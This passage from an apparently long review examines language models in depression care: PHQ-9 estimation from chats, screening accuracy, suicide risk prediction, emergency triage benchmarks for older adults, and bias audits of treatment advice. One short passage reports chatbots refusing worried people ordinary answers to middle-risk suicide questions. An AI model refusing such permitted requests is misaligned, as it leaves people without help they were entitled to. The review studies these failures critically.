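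The study included 3,953 people who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in the first week. The researchers took an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a PHQ-9 total. Few users had low scores, so the team enlarged the training set with 2,413 people who had not completed the questionnaire. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated scores for 521 of them, all in the low range, and earlier versions of the team's own model estimated the rest.

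On 422 users held out from training, the model's PHQ-9 estimates had a mean error of 3.98 points out of 27 and a correlation of 0.67 with the users' questionnaire scores. At the usual cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 64%. The estimates clustered towards the middle of the scale. The model placed only one of 29 people with minimal symptoms and 51 of 127 people with severe depression in the right band. Some of the error may come from inaccurate questionnaire scores. An audit by another language model found that about 10% of a sample of conversations contradicted the person's PHQ-9 score, but there was no clinician's assessment to show which was right.

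Clinical notes also require no extra work from the patient. Tieleman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alves and colleagues that estimated PHQ-9 scores from prescribers' notes on 48,594 patients, with a correlation of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.81. Those figures are close to the chatbot's, but a note contains only what the clinician noticed and thought worth writing down, so the model has no basis for rating sleep if the clinician never asked about it.

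### The pooled accuracy of GPT-4

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) combined results from studies of screening and diagnosis. GPT-4 had a pooled sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.77 across four estimates. The older GPT-3.5 had lower sensitivity (0.70) but higher specificity (0.96). There were too few studies to pool results for depression separately, so these figures also cover anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidality. Some studies checked the model against a questionnaire, and others against a psychiatrist's diagnosis or the intended answer to a vignette.

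The review gives two ranges around each GPT-4 figure.

| | Pooled value | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.97 | 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.91 | 0.10 to 0.99 |

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average across settings. A prediction interval describes where the true value in one new setting is likely to fall, so it must also allow for differences between settings. In simplified form:

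- confidence interval = average ± *t* × SE
- prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ² is the variance between settings. The multiplier *t* is about 2 when there are many studies and more than 3 when there are four. Analysts do the calculation on a transformed scale that keeps the limits between 0 and 1. More studies would shrink SE and *t* but would not remove real differences between clinics.

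The prediction interval shows the range of accuracy a new clinic might see. GPT-4 might catch nearly all of the clinic's patients with these conditions or almost none, and it might clear nearly everyone else or flag most of them. The interval is wide partly because there are only four estimates, so its width doesn't prove that accuracy varies this much. But the clinic can't rely on 0.83 and 0.77 without testing GPT-4 on its own patients.

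### What a positive result is worth

Even if the pooled values held exactly, the meaning of a positive result would depend on how common depression is among the people tested. Positive predictive value is another name for precision, and its formula is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here is the calculation for 1,000 patients, treating the pooled values as if they applied to depression alone.

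| | 10% are depressed | 30% are depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 83 | 249 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 207 | 161 |
| Depressed but missed | 17 | 51 |
| Positive results that are right | 29% | 61% |
| Negative results that are right | 98% | 91% |

The first column might describe a general practice that screens everyone, and the second a clinic for people already seeking help with their mood. In the general practice, most people the system flags are not depressed, so a positive result there is a reason for a full assessment but far too weak a basis for a prescription. The positive predictive value is also very uncertain because specificity is uncertain. With sensitivity fixed at 0.83 and 10% of patients depressed, it rises from 9% to 90% as specificity goes from the bottom to the top of its prediction interval.

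The Ash model shows the same effect. In its test group, where about 80% of people scored 10 or more, 91% of its positive results were right. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 10% are depressed, only 22% of its positive results would be right.

### Tracking a known patient

When a clinician already knows that a patient has depression, they need to track whether the patient is improving. The size of a model's error in points is important for this, while prevalence matters little. A change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is generally considered meaningful, and the Ash model's average error is almost as large.

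How much this harms tracking depends on whether the error stays the same from week to week. If a model always scores a patient four points too high, the error cancels out when the clinician subtracts one score from another. If the errors are unrelated, the difference between two scores is less accurate than either score. Assuming the errors are also normally distributed, an average error of 3.98 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 for one estimate and 7 for the difference between two. Nearly half of patients whose depression had not changed would then appear to have improved or worsened by at least 5 points. Tieleman and colleagues compared each person's estimate with a single questionnaire, so their results don't establish which case is closer to the truth. Wu and colleagues tested their system over several sessions, but used conversations written by language models.

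There is some evidence from real patients with conditions other than depression. Leung and colleagues describe a study in which a language model's ratings of psychiatric notes detected improvement during treatment with clozapine, an antipsychotic. For depression, the PHQ-9 remains the better way to track a patient willing to answer nine questions. An estimate from conversation is more useful when patients stop returning questionnaires, which happens sooner among those who are not improving.

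A clinic that tracks patients this way also needs to keep the software unchanged or recheck it after each update. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B with different supporting software, typically 21% of screening decisions changed, although the interviews and prompts were identical. A similar update during treatment could make a patient appear to have relapsed or recovered.

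## Recognising suicide risk and other emergencies

Before choosing a drug, a clinician has to decide whether the patient is safe at home. Antidepressants take weeks to work, so a prescription does little for someone in immediate danger. A clinician who is worried about a patient's safety may also prescribe a smaller supply and book an earlier review. Clinicians often have a chance to act, because half of the people who die by suicide see a health professional in the month before, according to *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (2022).

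### How well clinicians predict suicide attempts

Clinicians are not good at predicting which patients will attempt suicide. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study of 89,957 patients in one American hospital group. Clinicians had rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high, and the researchers looked for emergency visits for a suicide attempt over the next 90 days. They also trained statistical models on the 87 items clinicians record during the assessment.

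| Where the assessment took place | Patients who attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC, clinicians' rating | AUC, best statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the emergency department, the clinicians' ratings were only slightly better than chance. The statistical models did better using the clinicians' own notes, so the clinicians had collected useful information but combined it poorly. Some of their apparent mistakes may also be successes, because a high-risk rating counts as wrong if the doctor admits the patient and so prevents an attempt.

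Attempts are also rare over a few months, which limits how well any method can predict them. Among 10,000 of these outpatients, 12 would attempt suicide within 90 days. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 10 of them, along with about 1,000 people who would not attempt suicide. In the emergency department, about one in six of the people flagged by the same test would attempt suicide.

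Most tests of language models use clinicians' judgement as the standard. This standard is weak for predicting who will attempt suicide in the coming months, but better for deciding how to respond to someone who describes a plan today, because the danger is already evident from the text.

### Early tests with invented cases

Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*, used four versions of a vignette about a woman called Jane. The versions varied in whether she felt like a burden to others and whether she felt cut off from them, two feelings that one theory of suicide treats as central. Each model read each version three times and rated Jane from 1 to 7 on six questions. The researchers compared the answers with earlier ratings by 379 mental health professionals, some of them still in training. These are the average ratings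 for the risk of a suicide attempt:

| | Neither feeling strong | Cut off from others | A burden to others | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, May 2023 version | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

GPT-4's ratings of suicide risk were close to the professionals' on all four vignettes about an invented patient, Jane, while both versions of GPT-3.5 rated the risk lower than the professionals did. The gap was widest when Jane felt like a burden but not cut off from others. In that vignette, the March version of GPT-3.5 rated her risk at 1.5 and the professionals rated it at 3.1. GPT-4 rated her mental pain higher and her resilience lower than the professionals did. However, the study covers only one patient, and because she is invented, there is no outcome to show whose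 ratings were right.

Two later studies examined how chatbots handle suicidal remarks and questions. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a training exercise for counsellors. The exercise contains 24 remarks by suicidal patients, each with two possible replies from a clinician. The models rated all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). Each model's final score is the sum of the differences between its ratings and those of suicide experts, so lower is better.

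On an exercise in rating replies, where lower scores are better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, GPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. One group of American counsellors scored 54.7 before training in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it, and Italian psychiatrists scored 55.7. Claude did better than all the human groups that McBain and colleagues list. But all three models rated replies too favourably, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average compared with the experts. The exercise dates from 1997, so it may have been in the models' training data, and judging a reply is easier than writing one.

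In the other study, McBain's group had the chatbots answer questions themselves. Thirteen clinicians first rated 30 questions about suicide on five levels, according to how likely a direct answer was to help someone harm themselves (PsyPost, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*). The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 answers was direct. The chatbots generally did well on the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). They were much less dependable on the questions in between, where a chatbot can fail by giving dangerous information or by refusing a worried person an ordinary answer.

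### Predictions about real patients

McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, compared models' estimates of suicide risk with what later happened to patients. Among 458,053 adults who had stayed on medical or surgical wards at two hospitals, they found 1,995 who later died by suicide or accident. They included accidents because death certificates record some suicides as accidents. They matched each of the 1,995 with five other patients of similar age, sex and physical health, and asked the models to estimate suicide risk from the discharge summary, the note a hospital writes when a patient leaves.

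GPT-4o had a c-statistic of 0.67. The c-statistic is a version of AUC for events that happen over time, so 0.5 is chance level. A small open model that reasons before answering, running on an ordinary computer, scored 0.64. The same model without the reasoning training also scored 0.64, so the written reasoning gave the researchers something to inspect but did not improve the ranking.

The matching made the task harder because the models couldn't use age or sex to tell patients apart. Even so, McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither model separates patients well enough for clinical use. The clinicians' similar figure of 0.64 on hospital wards doesn't show that the models match clinicians, because it comes from different patients and a different outcome.

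Patients' own words may reveal more than a discharge summary. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and six senior clinicians on short descriptions that patients had written when joining Brightside, an online mental health service that employs the researchers. GPT-4 and the clinicians tried to distinguish 140 patients who had reported suicidal thoughts with a plan from 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts, then tried again after learning whether each patient had attempted suicide before.

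| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, description only | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Clinicians, with past attempts | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, description only | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, with past attempts | 0.84 | 0.51 |

When the descriptions also stated whether the patient had ever attempted suicide, clinicians caught more of the patients with a plan and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-4 also caught more of these patients, but its false alarms rose from about 58 to about 98 among the 200 patients without a plan. Only 14 of those 200 had ever attempted suicide, so most of the extra false alarms concerned people whose descriptions now ended by stating that they never had. GPT-4 may have reacted more to the mention of suicide than to the meaning of the sentence.

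### The late-life depression benchmark

The most detailed recent test covers older people, in whom illness, frailty and confusion complicate assessment. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions that an older person or family carer might ask. Thirty were low-risk (needing a routine appointment or self-care), 30 were moderate-risk (needing an assessment the same day or within 72 hours) and 30 were high-risk (needing immediate emergency help).

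In July 2026 the team put the questions to GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Seed2.0 Pro through the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao websites. The prompt asked only for a clear and concise answer to an older patient or carer. The models had no guidelines, web search or extended reasoning, and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Two psychiatrists rated each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled important disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable.

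An acceptable answer had to pass every applicable test. It had to recognise each warning sign and age-related problem that determined what to do, make no major safety error, avoid under-triage and have at most minor omissions.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Seed2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, low-risk questions | 93.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Acceptable, moderate-risk questions | 80.0% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
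| Acceptable, high-risk questions | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Major safety error, high-risk questions | 13.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |

All three models did worst on the questions where mistakes matter most. An overall average hides this, since GPT-5.5 Instant still scored a respectable 78.9% across the 90 questions. The most common major safety error was failing to recognise suicide risk or treat it as urgent enough. In older people, the signs can be indirect, such as giving away possessions or talking about being a burden.

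Recognising an emergency was also easier for the models than explaining what to do until help arrives. The psychiatrists checked answers to 30 crisis questions for five steps: 

- acknowledging that the situation is serious
- sending the person for emergency help
- making sure they are not left alone
- involving someone they trust
- reducing access to anything they could use to harm themselves

GPT-5.5 Instant included every step in 40.0% of these answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 26.7% and Seed2.0 Pro in 13.3%. The models most often left out the last three steps.

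The under-triage figures rest on few answers. For GPT-5.5 Instant, 16.7% means 5 answers out of 30. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives this 95% confidence interval, where *p* is 5/30, *n* is 30 and *z* is 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.205 ± 0.131

The interval is 7% to 34%, compared with 14% to 44% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% to 54% for Seed2.0 Pro. These intervals overlap considerably, and the difference in acceptable answers between GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash across all 90 questions could be due to chance. Both did better than Seed2.0 Pro, but the test was in English and Doubao is a Chinese service, so the ranking might differ for its usual users.

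The interval also assumes a random sample of real emergencies, but the study team wrote the 30 questions as a stress test, with far more emergencies than a chatbot would normally encounter. The results show that these models can miss an emergency that psychiatrists recognise from the same text, but not how often this happens to the public. None of the paper's listed affiliations is a psychiatry department, although a panel of psychiatrists and a geriatric physician reviewed the questions and model answers before testing began.

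Xiao and colleagues also repeated 30 of the questions in new conversations about ten days later. The two answers led to the same action in 27 cases for GPT-5.5 Instant, 25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 for Seed2.0 Pro. The advice changed by two or more levels of urgency, or switched between emergency help and routine or home care, once for GPT-5.5 Instant, twice for Gemini 3.5 Flash and four times for Seed2.0 Pro. A carer who asks only once cannot tell whether asking again would produce different advice.

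### Missed danger and needless alarm

A missed emergency can end in a death. A false alarm does much less harm, but it can still lead to a frightening night in hospital, and a patient who regrets being honest may say less next time. If most alerts are false, clinicians also start to ignore them.

If missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the chance of an emergency is above 1/(1 + *R*). With *R* at 50, that is about 2%. The threshold depends on the action, because needlessly asking a patient directly about suicidal thoughts does very little harm, while needlessly sending them to hospital does a lot. A system can therefore prompt a clinician to ask on weak evidence and recommend hospital only on strong evidence.

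Models have both understated and overstated urgency. In the late-life benchmark, GPT-5.5 Instant gave advice that was not urgent enough 9 times and too urgent 7 times. Gemini 3.5 Flash (14 and 8) and Seed2.0 Pro (20 and 10) more clearly tended to understate urgency. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) found that an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, also tended to underestimate risk when they tested it on 100 transcripts from a German crisis line for young people (*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*). The appendix to a preprint of the study, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, reports a sensitivity for high risk of 0.44 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 0.38 when it gave examples, so the model missed more than half of the high-risk chats with either prompt.

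Levkovich and Elyoseph report that, on one of the questions about Jane, GPT-4 rated suicidal thoughts as more likely than the professionals did in all four vignettes. Some bias towards alarm is reasonable, but a system that advised hospital for everyone would not help a clinician decide whom to see first.

Whether a model underestimates or overestimates risk can also change with the task. GPT-3.5 rated Jane's risk too low, yet *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection* reports that in a test on Reddit posts, the model caught every suicidal post, but 43% of the posts it flagged were not suicidal. With GPT-4, adding one sentence about past attempts shifted the balance towards false alarms. A clinic therefore has to measure both missed cases and false alarms using its own prompt and patients.

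### Emergencies that look like depression

Besides suicide risk, three conditions are reasons to stop before prescribing. Each can look like ordinary depression in a short description, and can be dangerous to leave while waiting for an antidepressant to work.

| Invented patient | Clue | Possible emergency | Danger of treating it as ordinary depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man of 80 is withdrawn and has stopped eating | It began two days ago, and he is muddled in the evenings | Delirium, a sudden confusion with a physical cause | An infection or a harmful medicine goes untreated |
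| A woman of 70 is low and full of guilt | She is certain that she is bankrupt, though her bank statements show otherwise | Psychotic depression | She may act on the belief, and an antidepressant alone may not be enough |
| A man of 30 is miserable and irritable | He sleeps three hours a night, isn't tired and has spent his savings | Mania with depressive symptoms | An antidepressant can make the mania worse |

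In the late-life benchmark, failing to consider delirium or another sudden illness was a recurring major safety error. Of the 15 questions about confusion, dementia and similar problems, GPT-5.5 Instant answered 10 acceptably, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9 and Seed2.0 Pro 7. Each model matched its own score on the 15 questions about suicide, psychotic depression and psychiatric emergencies. The models did worse on these two topics than on the rest, but 13 of the 15 emergency questions were high-risk, so the low scores there may reflect the urgency of the cases as much as the subject.

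Mania has had less attention. It is not among the benchmark's six topics, and of the 66 studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed, only four examined bipolar or other mood disorders and two examined psychiatric emergencies. This gap is serious for any system that recommends antidepressants, because a patient who feels low may not think to mention a week of unusually high energy three years ago. Someone has to ask when the change began, whether the patient has ever needed very little sleep without feeling tired, and whether they hold any belief that their family finds impossible. With a fixed checklist, every patient can be asked these questions before the language model suggests a drug.

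## Choosing a first treatment, and whether the advice varies with sex, race or class

After ruling out an emergency, a clinician chooses a first treatment. Guidelines generally recommend starting with psychotherapy for mild depression and combining it with an antidepressant for severe depression, so a language model that has learned them should choose well.

### ChatGPT and French family doctors

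Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023), in *Identifying depression and its determinants upon initiating treatment*, gave ChatGPT eight versions of one vignette. In each, a doctor has just diagnosed major depressive disorder in a patient with three weeks of sadness, poor sleep and loss of appetite. The versions differ only in the patient's sex, type of work (blue-collar or white-collar) and severity of depression (mild or severe). In June 2023 the researchers ran each version ten times with GPT-3.5 and ten times with GPT-4. They asked what a primary care physician should suggest: watchful waiting, referral for psychotherapy, drugs, both psychotherapy and drugs, or none of these.

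The human answers came from an older survey, *General Practitioners' Choices and Their Determinants When Starting Treatment for Major Depression* (Dumesnil, Cortaredona and colleagues, 2012). Interviewers telephoned 1,249 French family doctors in late 2011 and gave each doctor one of the eight versions at random.

| Recommendation | French doctors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild depression: psychotherapy alone | 4.3% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
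| Severe depression: psychotherapy and drugs | 44.4% | 72% | 100% |
| Severe depression: drugs alone | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For mild depression, 48.3% of the doctors chose drugs alone and 32.5% chose drugs with psychotherapy. GPT-4 followed the guidelines almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 recommended psychotherapy alone in 28% of runs on severe depression, which is less treatment than the guidelines recommend.

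### Whether the comparison is fair

The interviewers asked the doctors what they would do, while the researchers asked ChatGPT what a doctor should do. Many of the doctors knew the textbook answer, since 71.2% agreed that psychotherapy alone is effective for mild to moderate depression and 61.3% thought it had a better balance of benefit and risk than antidepressants.

The doctors could also say they would provide psychological support themselves, an option missing from ChatGPT's list. Of those given a mild case, 60% said they would, as did 68.4% of those given a severe one. Some of the doctors counted under "drugs alone" were therefore probably planning to counsel the patient too.

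Access to therapy is another likely reason for the gap. In the survey, 90.9% of the doctors named the lack of reimbursement for psychologists and psychotherapists as a barrier to referral, and 78.6% said that patients waited too long to see a psychiatrist. Neither barrier applied to ChatGPT. However, Dumesnil and colleagues found that neither the barriers doctors perceived nor the number of psychiatrists nearby predicted their choices. But almost every doctor named cost, so there were few who didn't to compare them with. The analysis also covered only who prescribed antidepressants and who added psychotherapy to them, not who chose psychotherapy alone.

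The doctors' country matters more than the twelve years between the two sets of answers. French, British and American guidelines already recommended psychotherapy for mild depression in 2011, but France had some of the highest use of psychiatric drugs in Europe, so doctors elsewhere might have come closer to ChatGPT's answers.

The paper's comparison of drugs probably contains a mistake. It reports that 67.4% of the doctors who prescribed chose an antidepressant together with a sedative or anti-anxiety drug, and that 17.7% chose an antidepressant alone. But it also states that ChatGPT chose the combination more often than the doctors did, at 26% for GPT-3.5 and 32% for GPT-4. These statements are consistent only if the doctors' two figures were swapped, in which case the doctors chose an antidepressant alone about as often as GPT-4 did (68%). Either way, 18.5% of the doctors who prescribed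 chose a sedative or anti-anxiety drug without an antidepressant, which guidelines advise against and ChatGPT never did.

The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could apply a simple guideline rule to a simple case. It is weak evidence that GPT-4 would make better decisions than a doctor who has to find the patient a therapist.

### From one patient to 41 models

*Evaluating the Clinical Reasoning Capabilities of AI Language Models* (Mok, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a single vignette about a 50-year-old man with depression, serious heart disease and passive thoughts of suicide. Both models diagnosed depression, recommended psychotherapy with medication, and chose sertraline because it is relatively safe for the heart. Two psychiatrists judged the answers largely accurate.

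Sertraline is a sensible choice for this man, but a model that chose a suitable drug for only half of all patients would pass a one-patient test half the time. A model that recommended sertraline to everyone would also have passed. The explanations from both tested models cited his heart disease as the reason, and deleting it from the vignette would show whether it affected the choice.

A much larger test shows how much the wording of a request can affect the advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 invented cases, including one of moderate depression. Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a family member or the patient. The researchers set no correct answers, because experts often disagree about treatment. Instead, they asked 29 of the models to rate long lists of treatments as first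 choices for the same cases, from −3 to +3, and compared these ratings with what the models recommended in ordinary answers.

When models were asked an open question about what they would recommend, only 8 of the 239 commonly recommended treatments had an average rating below zero. When they were asked about one kind of treatment, such as medication or procedures, 136 of 777 did. Models often attached conditions to these options, such as saving them for patients whom other treatments hadn't helped. A clinician who asks "Are there any procedures you would recommend?" is more likely to get a list that includes poor first choices than one who asks an open question.

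The answers also varied with who seemed to be asking. Models advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to patients and families. When asked the open question about binge-eating disorder, models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. However, the clinicians' versions always named the diagnosis, while most of the others only described symptoms, so the audit can't separate the effect of the asker's role from the effect of naming the diagnosis.

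### Changing only the patient's sex or race

To test for bias, researchers write two versions of a vignette that differ only in the patient's sex or race, and compare the model's answers. Any consistent difference must come from the detail they changed. However, there are several ways to misapply this method.

The most common problem is random variation. Suppose a model's answer is venlafaxine in 60% of runs, bupropion in 30% and mirtazapine in 10%, whatever the patient's sex. Two runs will give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A researcher who runs the male and female versions of a case once each will therefore see different advice 54% of the time, even though the model has no sex bias. The solution is to run each version many times and check whether the two versions differ more than repeated runs of the same version do. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and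 Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a design that makes this comparison.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote 50 vignettes from 44 medical specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis. Four models each listed the five most likely diagnoses, ten times for each version of a vignette. At a temperature of 0.5, the combined lists for men and women contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this difference must be random, because the overlap between the men's and women's lists shrank as the researchers raised the temperature, from 0.76 to 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini on a scale where 1 means identical contents. The study can't show how much is random, because the researchers did not compare one set of answers about men with another set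 about men.

Swapping a patient's sex can also make a case impossible, so Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, had to remove mentions of menstrual cycles and some heights and weights from 30 published descriptions of people with eating disorders. They made four versions of each description, varying the patient's sex and their partner's sex, and ran each version three times for each of two questionnaires. GPT-4 estimated slightly worse mental quality of life for men than for women (12.8 against 15.1, p = 0.04). Its estimates of eating disorder severity did not differ significantly between men and women, and the partner's sex had no significant effect on either measure. The analysis accounted for many of the answers being about the same patient, but a single p value of 0.04 among several tests is still weak evidence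 of bias.

### Sex and class in the French vignettes

The French doctors did treat patients differently by sex and class. Going by the paper's figures, they prescribed antidepressants to about 63% of the women and 70% of the men. Among patients given an antidepressant, about 54% of white-collar workers were also referred for psychotherapy, compared with 42% of blue-collar workers. Some of this may be prejudice, since 59.2% of the doctors thought psychotherapy suits highly educated patients better. They may also have considered men's higher suicide rate, or doubted that a blue-collar patient could pay for therapy.

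Levkovich and Elyoseph found no significant difference in ChatGPT's recommendations by sex (p = 0.25 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4) or class (p = 0.49 and 0.82). GPT-4 gave the usual answer for the severity of the patient's depression in 79 of 80 runs, so it treated the groups alike on this question. But the question offered only five broad answers, so it could not show whether GPT-4 would suggest different drugs to men and women, or take their symptoms equally seriously.

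GPT-3.5 varied more, but the test was too small to detect a gap like the doctors'. With 20 runs on severe depression for each sex, a difference of seven percentage points would be one or two runs. Detecting it reliably would take about 700 patients of each sex. The test is too little evidence for a headline such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT outperforms human doctors in unbiased depression treatment recommendations*.

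### Race and sex in bipolar depression

Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, tested for bias in the choice of a specific drug. They wrote 50 vignettes and ran each one 20 times through GPT-4 with guideline text in the prompt. The patient was described as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in five runs each, for a total of 250 runs per group. They repeated the test without the guideline text.

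| Patient described as | Matched the experts' best choice, with guidelines | Included a poor choice, with guidelines | Matched the experts' best choice, without guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 53.2% | 13.2% | 25.2% |
| White woman | 51.2% | 12.8% | 23.6% |
| Black man | 50.4% | 11.6% | 20.4% |
| Black woman | 48.4% | 10.4% | 24.4% |

When GPT-4 had the guideline text, the overall test for a difference in best choices was significant (p = 0.02), as was the gap between Black women and white men after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03). Perlis and colleagues still suspect a false positive, because they see no obvious reason for the guideline text to introduce bias. That argument is weak, since the bias could come from GPT-4 itself.

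Their data give better reasons for doubt. Black women had the fewest matches with the best choice but also the fewest poor choices, and white men had the most of both. Without guidelines, Black men had the fewest matches, followed by Black women, but the differences were not significant.

The p values are also probably too small. The test uses only matched pairs of runs in which one version was right and the other wrong. The p value of 0.03 for Black women versus white men implies fewer than 20 such pairs. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the five runs of a version would usually give much the same answer. The result could therefore come from as few as four of the 50 vignettes. A real gap of 4.8 percentage points would still matter, as it would affect about one patient in 21, but establishing it would take many more vignettes.

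### Race and psychiatric advice

Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) examined the content of the advice in a study published in npj Digital Medicine. TechTarget reports that they gave ten psychiatric cases, covering five diagnoses, to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and NewMes-15, a model adapted for medical use. Each case had three versions, which stated, implied or omitted the patient's race, according to the summary in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025). The diagnoses stayed mostly the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American. For depression, one model suggested guardianship, in which a court lets someone else make decisions for the patient.

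The study had only about two cases for each diagnosis, so it shows that such changes can happen but not how often. Still, guardianship is a drastic suggestion for someone with depression, and a test that scored only the choice of drug would have missed it.

In a far larger test, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025)). The models sometimes changed how urgently a patient should be seen, which tests to order and what treatment to give, even though the clinical details were identical. Flathers and colleagues note that the models also varied in how often they suggested mental health services. One thousand cases are enough to establish that the problem is real, but the size of the effect may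 not carry over from emergency medicine to a depression clinic.

Other findings on race are mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, some of which found little or none.

Results may depend on how a vignette conveys the patient's background. The researchers who designed the pain audit expected models to treat patients alike when the prompt stated their race, but to rate pain lower for patients with Black or Hispanic names. If they are right, a test that only states race would make a model look fairer than it is with real records, which contain names. The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same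 information in English instead of Chinese.

### Different advice and unequal accuracy

Two patients can get different advice that is equally good. If a model suggests sertraline for a man and escitalopram, a similar SSRI, for an otherwise identical woman, neither patient is worse off. Identical advice can also be right for one patient and wrong for another. Valproate, a drug for bipolar disorder, can cause serious birth defects, so a model that recommends it equally to 30-year-old men and women puts some of the women's future children at risk.

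Researchers therefore have to decide for each vignette whether the answer should change with the patient's demographics. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers should not differ in 91% of paired questions, so a difference could be legitimate in the other 9%. The bipolar study used one expert reference for all four versions of each vignette, so its scoring could have marked GPT-4 wrong for correctly avoiding a drug because the patient might become pregnant.

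A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still give them different advice. Suppose it is right about the white man and wrong about the Black woman in 10 of 100 matched cases, and the reverse in another 10. Its accuracy is the same for both groups, but the patient's identity has changed the answer in at least 20 cases. The systematic review describes two studies of GPT-4 whose findings can both be true. One found no significant racial difference in its diagnostic accuracy, and the other found that it recommended advanced scans less often for patients from under-represented racial groups.

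Swapped vignettes are good for detecting differences in advice because the two patients are otherwise identical, but they can miss errors that arise from how real people talk about their symptoms. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) sets out to measure such errors by comparing how well models detect depression across sexes and ethnic groups in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. A clinic could make the same comparison with its own patients, but it would need a lot of them. If a model is right about 20 of 40 Black women, its true accuracy for that group could be from about 35% to 65%.

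## Choosing the next antidepressant: the first test of GPT-4

The French vignettes tested one simple rule about how to start treatment. Choosing the next drug after one has failed requires applying several rules at once, which may lead to different drugs. *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression* (Perlis, 2023) tested GPT-4 on this task about a month after OpenAI released it.

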